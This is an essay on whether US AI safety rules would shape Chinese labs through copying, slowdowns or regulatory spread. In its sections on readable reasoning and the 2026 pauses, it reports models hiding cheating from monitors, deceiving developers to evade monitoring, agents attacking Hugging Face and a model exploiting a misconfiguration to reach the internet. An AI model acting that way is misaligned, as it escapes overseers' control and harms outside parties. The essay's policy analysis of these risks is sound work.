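The computing threshold also leaves out developers who use little computing power for training. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters per token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold. Newer models may need far more. But California's definition counts only the training of the model itself and any later modifications. It doesn't mention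 the computing power used to train a teacher model, whose outputs the new model learns from. A follower that distils a covered model could therefore gain much of that model's ability and still stay under the limit.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

Disclosure rules wouldn't change what followers copy, because a follower that copies a model doesn't take on the duty to report on it. Suppose OpenAI tests whether a model can help make biological weapons and publishes a summary, as SB 53 requires. A Chinese lab then trains its own model on that model's answers. The new model has different abilities and weaknesses, so OpenAI's summary doesn't describe it, and the Chinese lab hasn't tested or disclosed anything.

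The three state laws give followers more to read. A lab in Hangzhou can download an American safety framework and see which risks the company tests for, which results would concern the company, and how it plans to respond. The lab will learn much less about accidents, because authorities in all three states will publish only anonymised, combined summaries of incidents, once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Companies can also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

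A disclosure law could change a model indirectly, because large developers have to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to fix a certain danger before release, breaking that promise can cost it up to $1 million in California. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. US labs had already been weakening their promises, so relying on these frameworks is a fairly unreliable way to influence anyone abroad.

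### Audits before release

No state requires an audit of a model before its release. Illinois requires annual audits, but they check whether the company is following its framework. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models before release. In August, after a White House meeting with leading AI companies, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government would not publish its rules. If the rules stay private, foreign labs can't copy them.

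If the United States did require audits before release, some of the resulting fixes would carry over to followers' copies. For example, an auditor might find that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin. If the company adds filters or trains the model to refuse, copiers can get around both, as they can with existing safeguards. But if the company retrains the model without the dangerous material, it never learns the advice, so nobody can extract it by distillation. Someone who downloaded the weights would have to teach the model that material from scratch.

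Only this last repair would be hard for a copier to undo, and it is expensive. It also doesn't help if the follower trains its own base model on web pages that contain the same advice. An audit rule would therefore pass the test only if it led to changes in the information the model contains.

### Liability

A liability rule makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes. A Chinese lab with no assets in the United States has little to fear from an American court, even if it copies an American model. The copy would include any design changes the US lab had made to avoid being sued, but the Chinese lab would have little legal reason to keep them and could drop any that were inconvenient.

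Liability might reach followers better through their American customers. Under SB 813, in a lawsuit over harm from developing, using or modifying an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. A US company that builds on a Chinese model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, might therefore want evidence that someone had audited the model, and might choose a supplier that could provide it. That would influence the Chinese lab only because it sells to Americans, so a lab that copied American work but sold only at home would be unaffected.

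### Licences for large training runs

No US law in late 2026 requires a licence to train a model. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement before operating in the state, but it covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's safety. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

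A licence covers one company's training run, so a follower can't acquire it by copying the result. If the government refused the licence, there would be no model to copy, which matters for the pace claim but wouldn't change the follower's own models. If the government attached conditions, some might carry over to followers' models. A condition about what data to leave out would work much like the audit repair above, while one about guarding the data centre would have no effect on copiers.

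A threshold based on computing power could also have the unwanted effect of encouraging US labs to look for ways to get more capability from runs just below the limit. Any methods they published would be especially useful to Chinese labs, which are short of chips.

### Bans on particular designs

A ban on a particular design is the type of rule most likely to change what followers copy. If US labs could not build a certain kind of system, their papers and open models would feature other kinds, and much of the software that everyone uses would be suited to those. A follower that took its main methods from the United States would then comply with the ban without knowing about it. This is plausible because Chinese labs have followed US labs on the largest changes of approach.

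The ban would stop working if the banned design were clearly better. Researchers would probably have published something about the design before the ban, and competitors would learn from the ban that the US government thought the design was powerful. A Chinese lab that had been waiting for someone else to show that an idea worked might take this as encouragement.

### Limits on publishing research or weights

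A US limit on publication would give followers less to copy, but it wouldn't make them publish less themselves. Most leading Chinese developers release their weights, and a US ban on releasing weights would not stop them. The limit might slow them down if they still depend on what US labs publish. It would also make every other rule in this list less likely to influence them, because they would see less of the work those rules had changed.

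### An example: reasoning that people can read

Suppose the United States required every frontier model's written reasoning to stay readable to human monitors, during training and in use. A monitor may notice that a model is planning to cheat on a test or get around a security control, even if its final answer looks fine. Labs would not have to show the reasoning to customers.

As of late 2026, no US law requires this. SB 53 comes closest. It requires a developer to report when its model deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the deception, and a developer that can't read its model's reasoning may discover less.

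A sensible version of the hypothetical rule would require US labs to keep a model's written reasoning grammatical and forbid training that teaches the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. What a follower inherited from the rule would depend on how it copied the US work.

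**Published research.** A follower that used a published American recipe designed to make models reason in ordinary words would start with a model that does so. But further reinforcement learning could make the reasoning harder to read, as R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese suggests. To keep it readable, the follower would also have to copy the part of the recipe that prevents this, but it could leave that part out without losing any correct answers.

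**Weights.** A lab that downloaded or stole the finished model would start with a model that complied. Its reasoning would be readable, but possibly nobody would read it, because the lab would not have the American lab's monitoring staff or software. Further reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less readable, and the lab would have no duty to check.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, would pass on readable reasoning very well if the American lab showed users the full reasoning. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, partly so that competitors could not train on it. When a lab does this, a follower gets only answers, or explanations that the model wrote afterwards, like those Anthropic says DeepSeek requested from Claude. A model trained on such explanations would produce tidy text, but that text might have little to do with how the American model solved the problem.

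**Demonstration and hiring.** The follower would learn from a successful product that reasoning models work, but if the product hid its reasoning, the follower wouldn't learn that models with readable reasoning work. A former employee of the American lab could explain how it kept the reasoning readable. They might also know which methods the lab had tried and had to give up because the rule didn't allow unreadable reasoning, and those methods could be more valuable to a competitor.

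So a follower would often start out complying, but whether it continued would depend mostly on how much performance it lost. DeepSeek has measured a small part of that loss. When it trained R1 to keep its reasoning in one language, performance fell slightly, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the result. A US rule requiring readable reasoning would probably spread to Chinese labs if it reduced performance by no more than that. Those labs already want readable reasoning because engineers need it to find faults and it helps them catch reward hacking.

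The disadvantage to US labs could become much larger. In December 2024 researchers at Meta published a method called Coconut, in which a model passes its internal numerical state from one step to the next instead of turning it into words. They tested it on a small model, with mixed results. But if a later version needed 30 per cent less computing power per question, a lab could answer about 43 per cent more questions with the same chips. A Chinese lab that couldn't buy enough advanced chips would have a very strong reason to use it. US labs would have to keep using the slower method of reasoning in words, while followers would have published work to build on and a reason to develop it further.

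The rule would therefore set a default that followers could abandon. They would be most likely to do so when the alternative was powerful, which is also when monitoring would matter most. The rule would still cover the American models, which have usually been the most capable, and a default that lasted two or three years might give researchers time to find other ways of monitoring.

### Influence needs openness, and the lead may need secrecy

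The example also shows a problem for supporters of the copying argument. A US lab can best pass on readable reasoning by letting everyone read it, but that also makes its model much easier to distil. More generally, the United States can influence followers through copying only if they can see its work, but protecting the US lead seems to call for secret methods, closed weights and blocked access.

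The first argument for secrecy is that followers choose what to copy. A Chinese lab can benefit immediately from a published training method and ignore any safety practice described in the same paper. Open weights are worse on this view, because users can remove the safeguards. A larger lead might also give US labs time to follow strict rules, as Amodei told senators in 2023. US policy has recently moved in this direction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, and leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

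The case for openness is that secrecy may not protect much. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that most leading AI companies in the United States and China probably already understand the technical measures of AI progress that US labs keep private. If so, publishing them would do little for Chinese labs but would help outside researchers and the government understand the risks. Fist and colleagues want companies to be as open as they were in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail. They also recommend extending the US lead, and would make an exception to this openness for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet know about.

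That exception is sensible, but it covers the work that would give the United States the most influence. Followers have copied American labs most faithfully on new basic approaches, the kind of work a lab would keep secret under this policy. By the time an approach was safe to publish, Chinese labs might have found their own version, without the American safety features.

If US companies succeeded in blocking distillation and stopped publishing their methods, Chinese labs might fall further behind, but whatever they built next would draw less on American choices. A US design rule would then affect fewer models abroad than it would today. Supporters of secrecy can accept this if they want the lead mainly to give US labs time to be careful, but not if they also rely on the direction claim and expect US rules to make Chinese models safer.

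Part of the conflict goes away if labs separate what makes a model safe from what makes it capable. Toner argues that the two overlap very little in most of the information that governments and the public need. In the readable-reasoning example, a US lab could publish its monitoring software and its method for keeping reasoning readable, but keep the reasoning itself from customers. The more capable followers, which can train their own models, could then use the method, but those that rely on distillation, or copying another model's outputs, would get little help.

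### Safety research can spread without a rule

Critics of the approach can reply that none of this needs a law, because publishing useful research was enough in three cases. RLHF spread to China without a law, and so did tests of whether a model resists being shut down. Z.ai used CyberGym on GLM-5 after researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made it public.

Governments can add to this supply without regulating anyone. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI, including how to monitor AI agents and when a risk is too high. They also want CAISI to ask foreign AI companies for their views. California will publish the criteria it uses to approve auditors under SB 813, and the approved organisations will have to send the state annual summaries of their methods. A Chinese company could use any of these that became public without admitting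 it was following American rules.

This reply is right about tools, but labs that copy a tool aren't obliged to use it. Z.ai, for example, treated its CyberGym score as an achievement rather than a warning. Even in the United States, California's legislature concluded that voluntary publication was not enough, because some developers' reports were inconsistent or incomplete. A law can correct that for the companies it covers, and it may also lead to better tests and more detailed results that others can copy. But a Chinese lab would still have to choose to run the tests before release and to hold back a model that failed them.

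## If US labs slowed down, would followers slow down too?

Obeying a US rule could slow US labs even if nobody abroad copied the safety practice behind it. The pace claim is that followers would then slow down too, like the cyclist in the slipstream in Toner, Xiao and Ding's essay. Whether they would slow down depends on how much of their progress comes from the leader. A simple model shows why we can't work this out from the lag alone. The model's numbers are illustrative, although the leader's speed is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

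### A model of catching up

Suppose a follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds *a* points a year to its score on some index of capability. It also copies the leader, and gains more from this the further behind it is, because there is more to copy. If *b* is its rate of catching up, then:

follower's progress per year = a + b × gap

Let the leader gain 15 points a year and the follower trail by 5 points, or four months. Two very different followers could hold this position. A pure replicator does no research of its own (a = 0) but copies quickly (b = 3), so it gains 3 × 5 = 15 points a year. A largely independent follower gains 10 points from its own research (a = 10) and 5 more by copying slowly (b = 1), which also makes 15. As long as the leader keeps up its speed, their scores look exactly the same. They respond differently when it slows down:

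| Leader's new speed | Pure replicator | Largely independent follower |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | Settles 4 points behind, gaining 12 a year | Settles 2 points behind, gaining 12 a year |
| 7.5 points a year | Settles 2.5 points behind, gaining 7.5 a year | Draws level after about 1.1 years |
| 0 | Closes in on the leader's level and stops there | Draws level in about five months |

Neither follower slows down at once, because the gap is initially unchanged. As the gap closes, there is less to copy. The pure replicator eventually slows as much as the leader did, and is still four months behind at the lower speed. The independent follower always gains at least 10 points a year, so it will eventually pass a leader that gains only 7.5. The formula stops being useful at that point, since US labs could then copy the follower.

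The pace claim can therefore hold for a small slowdown but fail for a large one. If US rules cut the leader's speed by a fifth, to 12 points a year, both followers eventually slow by a fifth. The claim fails only when the leader's pace drops below what the follower can manage through its own research. We can't work out where that point is from a four-month lag, because a follower with that lag could be one that would stop if US labs stopped or one that would overtake them within half a year.

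China's lag fell from about two years to well under one while the best US models were improving faster than before. If *a* and *b* had stayed fixed, that faster US progress would have left a pure replicator the same number of months behind and an independent follower further behind. Chinese labs must therefore have got better at research, copying, or both. Their published inventions suggest better research and the distillation campaigns suggest better copying, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

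### Talent, money and computing power

Few people in this debate think Chinese labs lack talent. Even *2028*, the Anthropic paper that argues for holding China back, calls their talent "world-class". Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek could hire top graduates partly because the United States had made it hard for them to come. If he is right, US visa policy has raised *a*.

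Chinese labs have much less money than US labs. Graylin puts US spending on AI at over $1 trillion a year and Chinese spending at $50 billion to $80 billion. But this could change quickly. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cites reports that Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

The Chinese government could add more. Graylin thinks it mainly wants good-enough AI throughout the economy, and that only one or two Chinese labs share the American interest in building artificial general intelligence. Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, warns against relying on that view. He notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese Communist Party has a record of redirecting capital quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. A US slowdown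 might look like such an opportunity, so *a* could rise as the leader slowed.

A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements of its own. It also needs chips to copy through distillation, because it has to train its own model on the outputs it collects from another lab's model. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would hamper distillation for this reason.

The US advantage in computing power is large, but estimates of it depend heavily on policy. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one or two years. He also cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only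 about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China.

### Do chip controls push China towards self-reliance?

Lowering *a* would have a different effect from lowering *b*. Suppose the United States halves the independent follower's rate of copying, perhaps by blocking distillation. The gap grows from 5 points to 10. If the leader then halves its speed, the follower still catches up, but after 2.2 years instead of 1.1. Suppose instead that the United States leaves copying alone and halves the follower's own research speed, from 10 points a year to 5. The gap also grows from 5 points to 10, but when the leader halves its speed, this follower never catches up. It settles 2.5 points behind and moves at the leader's pace. Blocking distillation would therefore delay the follower catching up, while chip controls could make the pace claim true if they slowed Chinese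 research enough.

Anthropic thinks the chip export controls have worked where they apply. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It says Chinese labs have stayed close to US labs through distillation and by getting round the controls. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which US law permitted at the time because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Tom's Hardware cites a report from late 2026 that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it could no longer get enough advanced chips.

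Critics reply that the controls will eventually raise *a* by pushing China to build a chip industry that the US can't restrict. Graylin was working in China when the early restrictions came in. He says the government called his friends in the semiconductor business the next day to offer money and help finding customers, and that later rules made data centres buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers. He also says a Chinese food delivery company trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is also moving its software to Huawei chips.

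Anthropic sees little evidence that this will threaten the US lead in chips. It points out that Beijing started its main semiconductor programmes years before the controls. It also notes that Chinese manufacturers still can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Alexander adds that China has always eventually made its own versions of important technologies, even when it could buy them.

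After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing made companies get approval to buy it, and Graylin inferred from remarks by the US Commerce Secretary that none had been sold. He takes this as a sign that China values independence more than reaching a benchmark two or three months earlier. But it also weakens the case for relaxing US export controls, because Beijing kept protecting its chipmakers after Washington relaxed one. The earlier controls may already have persuaded Beijing not to rely on American chips. Even so, lifting them now probably wouldn't end China's chip programme, and any chips that did arrive would speed up Chinese labs immediately.

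Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, says that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the risk that US chip controls speed up China's chip industry matters more, and the controls' benefit matters less. If US labs slowed down in the next few years, Chinese labs would still be short of chips, but by the 2030s they might not be.

### What would safety rules cost US labs?

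In the model, a small slowdown leaves the US ahead of either kind of follower, so it matters how much the rules would slow US labs. Alexander tried to estimate this for laws like California's SB 53. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. If OpenAI needed $25 million to do similar tests itself, that would be about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 per cent of training costs. He allowed another 1 per cent for whatever safety campaigners asked for next, such as outside audits.

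With the full 2 per cent, a US lab that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one or two years. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to that lead, the rules would shorten the US lead by three to six days.

Alexander thought the rules might even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they secure their unreleased models, which could make theft harder. Chip tracking, which safety campaigners also want, would make smuggling harder. He also hoped that modest rules now might prevent a disaster and the much harsher rules that would probably follow.

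Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not with his arithmetic. He argued that a company can't separate safety work from its other work, so safety work also slows down people outside the safety budget. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he thinks the lawyers slow the company down by far more than that. He also suspected that extra compliance would put off some of the brilliant young researchers the labs want to hire. A reader replied that many of the strongest researchers he knew had chosen Anthropic, and that nearly all of them wanted to build advanced AI with some care.

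Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he says the company presumably thinks they are worth it. He also notes that labs already spend heavily to protect their models, and that stopping espionage would help the US stay ahead only if espionage were driving Chinese progress, which he doubts.

Figures from 2026 give Krishnan some support. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring what its models do during training and testing used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also said that moving research to more secure systems had brought "great cost and delays". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, while its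 product teams stopped developing most new features.

OpenAI's 20 per cent applies only to the computing power being monitored, while Alexander's 1 per cent applies to the whole cost of training a model, so the two are not comparable. If the 20 per cent applied to the whole cost, Alexander's conversion would give a loss of one or two months, before counting any delay. Neither company was obeying a law, either. Alexander's 1 per cent could be about right for the state laws, which mostly require companies to publish plans, run tests and report accidents. A law that made every lab do what OpenAI did in August would cost much more.

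Graylin says Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release without slowing the industry much, and he thinks sensible rules wouldn't slow the United States either. But the Chinese rules mostly concern what a chatbot says to the public, so we can't tell from them how much AI development would slow if labs had to delay a training run until somebody had shown it was safe.

### How much of the lead could the United States spend?

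Even a rule that set US labs back might be worth having if the United States had time to spare. In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (September 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman split the problem into two main questions: how much more would a rule slow US labs than foreign ones, and how bad would that be?

His answer to the first question depended partly on how much US progress helps Chinese progress (*b* in the model) and partly on what US labs were already doing. A rule that matches their current practice won't slow them, but it won't make them much safer, except by holding careless companies to the same standard and stopping careful ones from getting worse. He thought it "very unlikely" that China would follow US regulation voluntarily.

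For the second question, he asked how far behind China was, how well the United States could deny it computing power, and how much safer the leading US labs were than the Chinese ones. His impression was that the US labs were a lot safer. He also asked whether spending time now would leave less for later, when AI might be more dangerous, and whether the US government would drop a rule once the US lead started to shrink.

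Stein-Perlman guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading labs much. He said he would reconsider if foreign labs were further behind than he believed, or if the leading US labs were less safe compared with others. Foreign labs don't seem to be further behind, since China's lag is shorter than in 2023. The incidents of summer 2026 should lower anyone's opinion of how well US labs control their models, but they aren't evidence that Chinese labs do any better.

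His worry about the government changing its mind looks reasonable too. In the summer of 2026 President Trump was considering safety controls on US models, but he told reporters he didn't want restrictions that would make the country "come in second to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026).

Krishnan thinks the stakes depend on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. He lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve and how soon China could catch up. If AI systems soon start improving themselves and the race is close, he thinks a meaningful delay would be a disaster, because whoever built such systems first might win for good. If progress is gradual, he thinks losing would be more like ending up in Europe's position, which he considers "not that bad".

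Anthropic wants to lengthen the US lead first. *2028* describes two possible versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If US labs make a sudden leap in 2028, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Labs in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic says the US and its allies need to act in 2026 to get the first outcome.

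A long lead would make a slowdown much less risky. Suppose a follower in the model still gained 10 points a year from its own research but copied so slowly that it trailed by 12 months. If US labs halved their speed, the follower would take about 3.3 years to catch up, three times as long as one that trailed by four months.

Anthropic also expects a US lead to help in talks with Beijing. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries could agree on a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead.

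Jeffrey Ding disagreed with almost every part of this. He noted that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the company was now talking about 2028. Ding found in his research that armies and economies took decades to absorb technologies such as electricity. He acknowledged that AI might be different if it could speed up its own development. But when three OpenAI engineers tried to build a product without writing any code themselves, for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Ding expects a whole economy to need much longer to adjust.

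He also doubted that a big US lead would make AI safer. He cited Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of AI races, in which adding competing teams can sometimes reduce the danger. That result is about the number of teams, so it is weak evidence about how far ahead the first one should be. His stronger point is that tighter chip controls could damage the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if the two countries later need to use the chips to check that both are keeping an agreement.

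Graylin doubts that controls can produce such a lead. He says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening the controls. His latest figure is lower than most of the measured lags, and we don't know how small the gap would have become without controls. Tom's Hardware's estimate that the gap might grow to nine months came after the government had restricted the renting of chips abroad.

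Qian raises a different problem, that nobody seems to know how long a lead would be enough. She quotes Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably, but none of them had a clear answer when she asked how far. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Anthropic does give a target of 12 to 24 months, but *2028* doesn't say that US labs should slow down once they reach it.

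The model shows another weakness in Amodei's limit. US labs could slow down indefinitely without losing their lead over a pure replicator, but if they stopped altogether, a largely independent follower would close a four-month gap in about five months. A fixed limit makes sense only if followers don't slow down too, so anyone who believes the pace claim should think the United States can slow down by more than its lead without losing it.

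### The pauses of 2026

Two leading US labs slowed down for a while in the summer of 2026, which gives us a rough test. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company didn't restart its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI also delayed releasing Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack but was unusually good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026).

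OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of its test systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

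Chinese labs kept releasing models throughout. By 5 August the Los Angeles Times had counted five notable ones in eight weeks, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in August. In October NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Chinese developers had released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

This doesn't show that Chinese labs would carry on at full speed without US labs to follow. The two counts aren't comparable, because the first covers only notable models, and releasing more models isn't the same as making faster progress. Labs also take months to train a model, so most of Qwen3.8-Max's training probably happened before OpenAI paused anything. If the pauses did leave Chinese labs with less to copy, we would expect to see the effect in models released around the end of the year or later.

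US labs didn't stop completely. OpenAI said its first pause "did not halt all research", and Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments. Meta kept going, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. Chinese labs could still study and distil every US model already on sale. The months before the summer aren't a clean baseline for comparison, because in April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

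The pauses were also much too short to tell the two kinds of follower apart. In the model, if the leader stops completely for two weeks, the gap falls from 5 points to 4.46 for the pure replicator and 4.43 for the independent follower. That difference is too small to detect, since Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The leader would have to stop for almost four months before the two followers were one point apart.

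The wider gap reported in late November also doesn't show whether followers would slow down if US labs did, because the limits on chip rentals, the stronger defences against distillation and the changes to the tests could each explain it.

A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected Amodei's call to slow down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit. His response makes it seem less likely that DeepSeek would slow down by choice. But the pace claim is that Chinese labs would run short of things to copy, and so would slow down whether they wanted to or not.

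## Do other governments adopt US rules?

US rules could also influence AI in other countries even if no foreign lab copies US technology. A company that has changed its product to satisfy one government may sell the same product everywhere. Other governments may write similar laws, standards bodies may turn a national practice into an international norm, or governments may negotiate common rules. For example, if China required tests for dangerous capabilities, a Chinese lab would have to run them even if its research was entirely original.

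Most research on how technology rules spread is about the European Union, largely because of its 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules in other markets, and de jure when other governments adopt similar rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought parts of the EU's proposed AI Act would probably have both effects. They expected US rules to spread less, because the United States was unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU.

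### Selling one version everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung give five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely. The market has to be large enough that companies stay in it, and it helps if a few multinationals dominate. The rules must be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect. Regulators need the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them. Demand must hold up even if compliance makes the product more expensive or worse. This is a real concern here, because the European Commission estimated the extra cost at 6 to 10 per cent of investment in high-risk systems. Finally, keeping a separate version for other markets must be expensive, a condition that *Brussels effect or experimentalism* calls non-divisibility.

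In simplified form, a company sells the regulated version abroad if:

revenue abroad from the regulated version − cost of complying abroad > revenue abroad from a separate version − cost of maintaining that version

Suppose a lab could earn $1 billion a year abroad from an unregulated version of its model. If it sold the regulated version there instead, it would lose $20 million in sales and spend another $10 million on monitoring, leaving $970 million. Maintaining a separate unregulated version would cost $50 million a year, leaving $950 million, so the lab sells the regulated version everywhere. But if the law only requires a label that the lab can switch off abroad for $1 million, foreign customers won't get the label.

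Making a second version of a model costs most when a rule affects training, because the lab would have to train two models. Rules about training data should therefore have more effect abroad than rules about disclaimers. Foreign labs that copy a model are also most likely to inherit the effects of rules about training, so these rules should spread most by both routes.

The GDPR had a clear effect of this sort. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58 per cent of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. The evidence for AI is weaker. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for meeting these duties, while Meta refused. The labs sell much the same models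 in Europe and elsewhere, so an assessment done for the EU also covers what customers in other countries get. But all three signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to say how much the EU changed their practices.

### Would US labs carry US rules into China?

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think that no jurisdiction is likely to impose its AI rules on the rest in the short to medium term. They treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or try to evade the rules. If they evade them, the government can step up enforcement, perhaps by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerate the evasion. Companies that find the rules too costly can leave.

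When many governments play this game at once, the three see four possible results. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may harmonise. One jurisdiction's rules may spread, as when Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or each country may insist on its own AI whatever the drawbacks. The three expect a milder version of this last result, in which governments keep control of what they consider vital, such as chips and training data, and cooperate where the benefit is obvious. They call this strategic fragmentation. The full article, *AI regulation* (2025), adds that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules.

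Their main reason is that governments now see AI as a matter of national power, so they will give up more to keep their own rules on AI than to keep their own rules on phone chargers. The Brussels effect also depends on companies choosing to comply with EU rules, and they can choose to stay out of the market instead. Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe because of legal uncertainty, so Europeans went without those models, at least for a time, rather than getting compliant versions.

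If a US law made US companies train safer models, very few people in China would get those models through ordinary sales. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, and OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. Lancieri and his colleagues note that Google and Meta had already pulled out rather than comply with Chinese censorship. Siegmann and Anderljung also doubted that companies would carry foreign AI rules into China, so we can't use the absence of US labs there to judge who is right about the rest of the world. US labs do sell in India and Brazil, and a US rule about training could easily affect the models they sell there, but it wouldn't change what DeepSeek sells to the same customers.

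Chinese companies could end up following foreign rules in China too if they wanted foreign customers. In 2022 this seemed unlikely, because China's dominant technology companies mostly operated at home, and those that expanded abroad kept their foreign products separate from their Chinese ones, as ByteDance says it does with TikTok. Chinese AI is less confined to China in 2026, when Airbnb and Cursor build on Chinese models. A Chinese lab might decide that one carefully tested model for all markets is cheaper than separate models for China and abroad. But a lab that publishes its weights can win foreign users without selling them anything, so foreign regulators have fewer ways to pressure it.

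### Which governments have borrowed AI laws?

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways in which one government's law can end up in another's. Another government may copy the text because it expects the law to work or has seen it work elsewhere. Officials from the first government may promote their approach in international bodies. Companies that already comply with the law may lobby for the same law at home, so that their local competitors bear the cost too. Or the first government may make access to its market depend on equivalent rules. Japan, for example, strengthened its privacy law and then received the EU's approval for easier data transfers.

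Lobbying by companies has a better record of spreading rules in the United States than in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case where it spread an EU rule, a scheme for environmental audits. But such lobbying spread California's standards for car emissions and pollution to the federal government and to other countries. Something similar may be happening with AI, since New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, but so far these laws have spread only within the United States.

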